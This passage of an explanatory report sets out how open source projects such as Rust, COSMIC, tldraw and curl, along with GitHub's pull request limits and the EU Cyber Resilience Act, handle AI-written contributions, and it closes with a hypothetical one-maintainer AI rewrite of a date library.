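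Some projects refuse AI-written code altogether. COSMIC, a desktop environment for Linux, joined them this autumn. Its contributors must now confirm that their pull requests contain no AI-generated code, comments or descriptions, according to Linuxiac's *COSMIC Stops Accepting LLM-Generated Content in Pull Requests* (2026). The maintainers of yt-dlp, who stopped following Bun after its port, ban AI tools for every kind of contribution. So do the maintainers of Zig, who want review to train people.

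### What Rust requires of AI-written code

The Rust project has some of the most detailed rules. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains why five Rust teams adopted them in August. The project's main repository, which holds the compiler and standard library, had 1,281 open pull requests. Reviewers could no longer take a polished pull request as a sign that its author had worked hard, understood the code or planned to keep contributing.

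Under the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy*, contributors may use AI freely to ask questions or check their own work. If AI writes the code, the change has to meet these conditions:

- The contributor discloses the use of AI.
- A reviewer has agreed to look at the change before the contributor opens the pull request.
- The change is very unlikely to weaken Rust's guarantee that safe code cannot cause memory faults.
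- Tests cover every unusual case that the author or reviewer can think of.
- The author and the reviewer both commit to understanding the code fully.

Contributors must also write their own documentation, including the comments that explain why each `unsafe` block is safe. Bun has so many of them that this rule alone would have added a lot of human work to the port.

The policy allows AI review but not as a replacement for human review. If AI-written changes make up more than half of those merged in six weeks, the project stops merging new ones for at least ten days. Bun's maintainers say most of their open pull requests come from Claude, so Bun could soon exceed that limit.

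Rust's teams know they cannot enforce many of these rules. They wanted to make people choose between following the policy and knowingly breaking it. Honest contributors will probably check more as a result, but dishonest ones can still claim to understand code that an agent wrote.

### Controls on who may submit

Other controls restrict who may send code, whatever its quality. In February 2026, GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) announced that maintainers could turn pull requests off or accept them only from collaborators. In June, GitHub (2026) added a limit on how many pull requests a person can have open at once in a project. The limit applies only to people without write access, who cannot change the project's code directly. Draft pull requests do not count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Since August, organisations have been able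 to set one limit for all their projects, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026).

Some maintainers say the limit has helped. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says it lets the project keep accepting outside work at a level it can manage. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, an AI agent project, says it has made his team want to review pull requests again. Both comments come from GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, which promotes the feature and gives no figures on review times or how many newcomers left.

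GitHub acknowledges that the per-project limit on pull requests does not stop people from sending them to hundreds of projects. Even a strict limit would hardly have slowed the agent Kai Gritun, which sent about one to each project.

Tldraw went further in January 2026 and began automatically closing every pull request from outside contributors. The rule restricts only who may submit code, and tldraw's own team still writes code with AI.

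In the same month, curl ended its bug bounty, which had paid people who reported real security flaws. Stenberg had threatened since May 2025 to ban anyone who sent AI slop, but reports still rose to eight times their usual number in one week that July. Ending the payments probably helped stop the slop by April, because false reports could no longer earn money. Better models probably helped too, since reports to the Linux kernel, which had no bounty, also improved.

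One objection to these controls is that they judge the sender and burden newcomers. Pipeline Mag's *Open Source Triages AI Slop by Sender, Not Code, and Newcomers Pay* (2026), an article labelled as AI-generated, reports that since October 28 maintainers have been able to exempt people from the limit if their accounts are old enough or they have had enough changes merged. It also describes a bot on Hugging Face's Transformers project that flags new GitHub accounts. The article argues that pull requests should be closed for reasons anyone can check, such as a failed build or a duplicate submission.

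Reviewers seem to rely less on a newcomer's profile than these tools do. The reviewers Rahman and colleagues surveyed put more weight on how a newcomer took part in the current review than on their reputation. Account age is also a weak defence against an attacker as patient as Jia Tan.

Limiting newcomers to one or two open pull requests burdens them less than closing the project to outsiders, because they can still show what they can do. Rahman and colleagues cite research by Pinto and colleagues in which casual contributors were 49% of the contributors to popular projects but made less than 2% of the commits. A project that closes to outsiders may therefore lose little code but many of the people who might have become maintainers.

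### Do the rules bind maintainers?

Most of these controls exempt maintainers. GitHub's limits do not apply to anyone with write access, and tldraw closes only outsiders' pull requests. Mypy, a tool that checks Python code for errors, will close pull requests written largely by AI if they come from new contributors, but its rule does not mention established contributors.

Hora and colleagues list ten measures that projects use against AI slop, most often closing pull requests and banning users. None of the ten requires a maintainer to get a second approval, announce a rewrite in advance or publish a trial version. The study was not looking for such rules, so some projects may have them elsewhere. One of the ten measures could also bind maintainers, because some projects ban pull requests by autonomous agents no matter who runs them. Under such a ban, Bun's team might have to stop using robobun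 to make changes.

Some projects' bans on AI-written code apply to everyone as worded. Maintainers of Zig and yt-dlp, for example, may not merge it. Rust's policy applies to reviewers as well as authors. Under the Rust Project's *Reviewing with LLMs*, reviewers should not merge code unless they are confident in that part of the program. Members of the Rust organisation may make exceptions to the rule against risky AI-written changes, but the policy strongly discourages this, and another person must still review the code.

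Rules on advance notice and second approval are more common in projects' general procedures than in their AI policies. LLVM's code review rules, which predate its AI policy, require developers to get significant changes reviewed before merging them. Rust's contribution guide asks people who plan major restructuring of the compiler to consider making a proposal first. According to the Rust Project's *Proposals, Approvals and Stabilization*, another team member has to support such a proposal, and the rest of the team then has ten days to object. New compiler code also goes through two kinds of test release before it reaches most users.

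A port like Bun's would have had to pass all these steps in Rust's main repository. Ten days is a short time to examine a million lines, but in that time someone could still ask for a staged plan or for continued fixes to the old version.

These procedures work because Rust has several teams, and a major change to the AI policy needs approval from each team that adopted it. A maintainer who works alone can change the project's policy along with the code, without anyone else's approval. GitHub lets projects require a second person's approval before a merge, but the owner can turn that setting off. A rule on self-merging is therefore useful mainly in projects with enough maintainers to enforce it.

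### What the Cyber Resilience Act adds

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software that businesses supply in the EU. Its main duties fall on manufacturers, meaning those who market a product under their own name. These duties apply whether people or AI wrote the code.

The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| September 11, 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe security incidents, including in products already on sale |
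| December 11, 2027 | The other duties of manufacturers, and those of open source stewards |

When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a fault in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more details within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines apply even if the fault is in an open source component.

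From December 2027, manufacturers must also take care that the components they use do not make the product insecure. The Act's introduction suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking it up in vulnerability databases, and running extra security tests. The tests matter more for a rewrite, because a newly rewritten library may have no entries in those databases only because nobody has had time to find its faults.

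A manufacturer that finds a fault in a component must fix it in the product and report it to whoever maintains the component. If it has written a fix, it must share the code. It must provide security updates for at least five years unless people will use the product for a shorter time, and it must keep those updates separate from new features where technically feasible.

This last duty can apply when a maintainer fixes a security fault only in the rewritten version. A company that uses the old version can then adopt the rewrite or write its own fix for the old code. If it writes its own fix, it must share it with the maintainer. The Act could therefore lead companies to pay to maintain old code that volunteers no longer have time for.

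Under an exception in the Act, companies that publish a new version of their own software may stop fixing the old one if users can move to the new version for free and without extra costs for adapting their systems. A rewrite that forces users to change their programs, as Bun 1.4 did for some, might not qualify.

Volunteers who publish free software non-commercially are not manufacturers under the Act, and people who only contribute code to someone else's project have no duties either. A foundation that gives lasting support to open source software meant for commercial use can be a steward. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and report exploited vulnerabilities in software they help develop. They do not have to check every release, and the authorities cannot fine them under the Act. Fines for manufacturers can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide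 turnover, whichever is higher.

### A one-person rewrite of a date library

Suppose Ana, a volunteer in Spain, is the only maintainer of a Python date library with 20 million downloads a month. Its 6,000 lines are under the MIT licence, and she has no written AI policy. Over a weekend, AI agents rewrite the library from scratch. The tests pass. She reads about a tenth of the new code, merges the rewrite and uploads it to PyPI as the next version.

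Ana has almost no further obligations. PyPI requires her to use two-factor authentication, and she has to keep the original copyright notice if any of the old code remains. She does not have to tell anyone that AI wrote the library, and the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to her because she earns nothing from it.

The table compares her position with what Rust's rules would require if they covered her library, and with what the Act requires of a company that sells thermostats in the EU with the library in them.

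| Check | Ana's own project | Under Rust's rules | The thermostat company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclose that AI wrote the code | No | Yes | No |
| Have a person read and understand all of it | No | Yes, both author and reviewer | No |
| Get a second person's approval | No | Yes | No |
| Announce the rewrite in advance | No | Probably, with ten days for objections | No |
| Test the new code | No | Yes | Yes, as part of testing the product, from December 2027 |
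| Publish a trial version | No | Yes, through Rust's usual releases | No |
| Report exploited faults to the authorities | No | No | Yes, if they affect its product, since September 2026 |

From December 2027, the company must also keep a list of the product's components, but the Act requires the list to include only those the company uses directly. If the thermostat includes Ana's library because a calendar package depends on it, the library may not be on the list, but the company is still responsible for the thermostat's security.

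Ana would probably become a manufacturer if she sold the library or charged for a version with extra features. If she joined a foundation, it might become a steward, but it would not have to read her rewrite unless its own rules required that.

Rust's conditions would be practical for a library of this size. At 200 lines an hour, a reviewer could read all 6,000 lines in 30 hours, less than one working week. Ana could ask another maintainer of date software to do the review, or ask one of the companies that rely on her library to pay for it. The thermostat company has a reason to agree, since from December 2027 it will have to show that it chose its components carefully.
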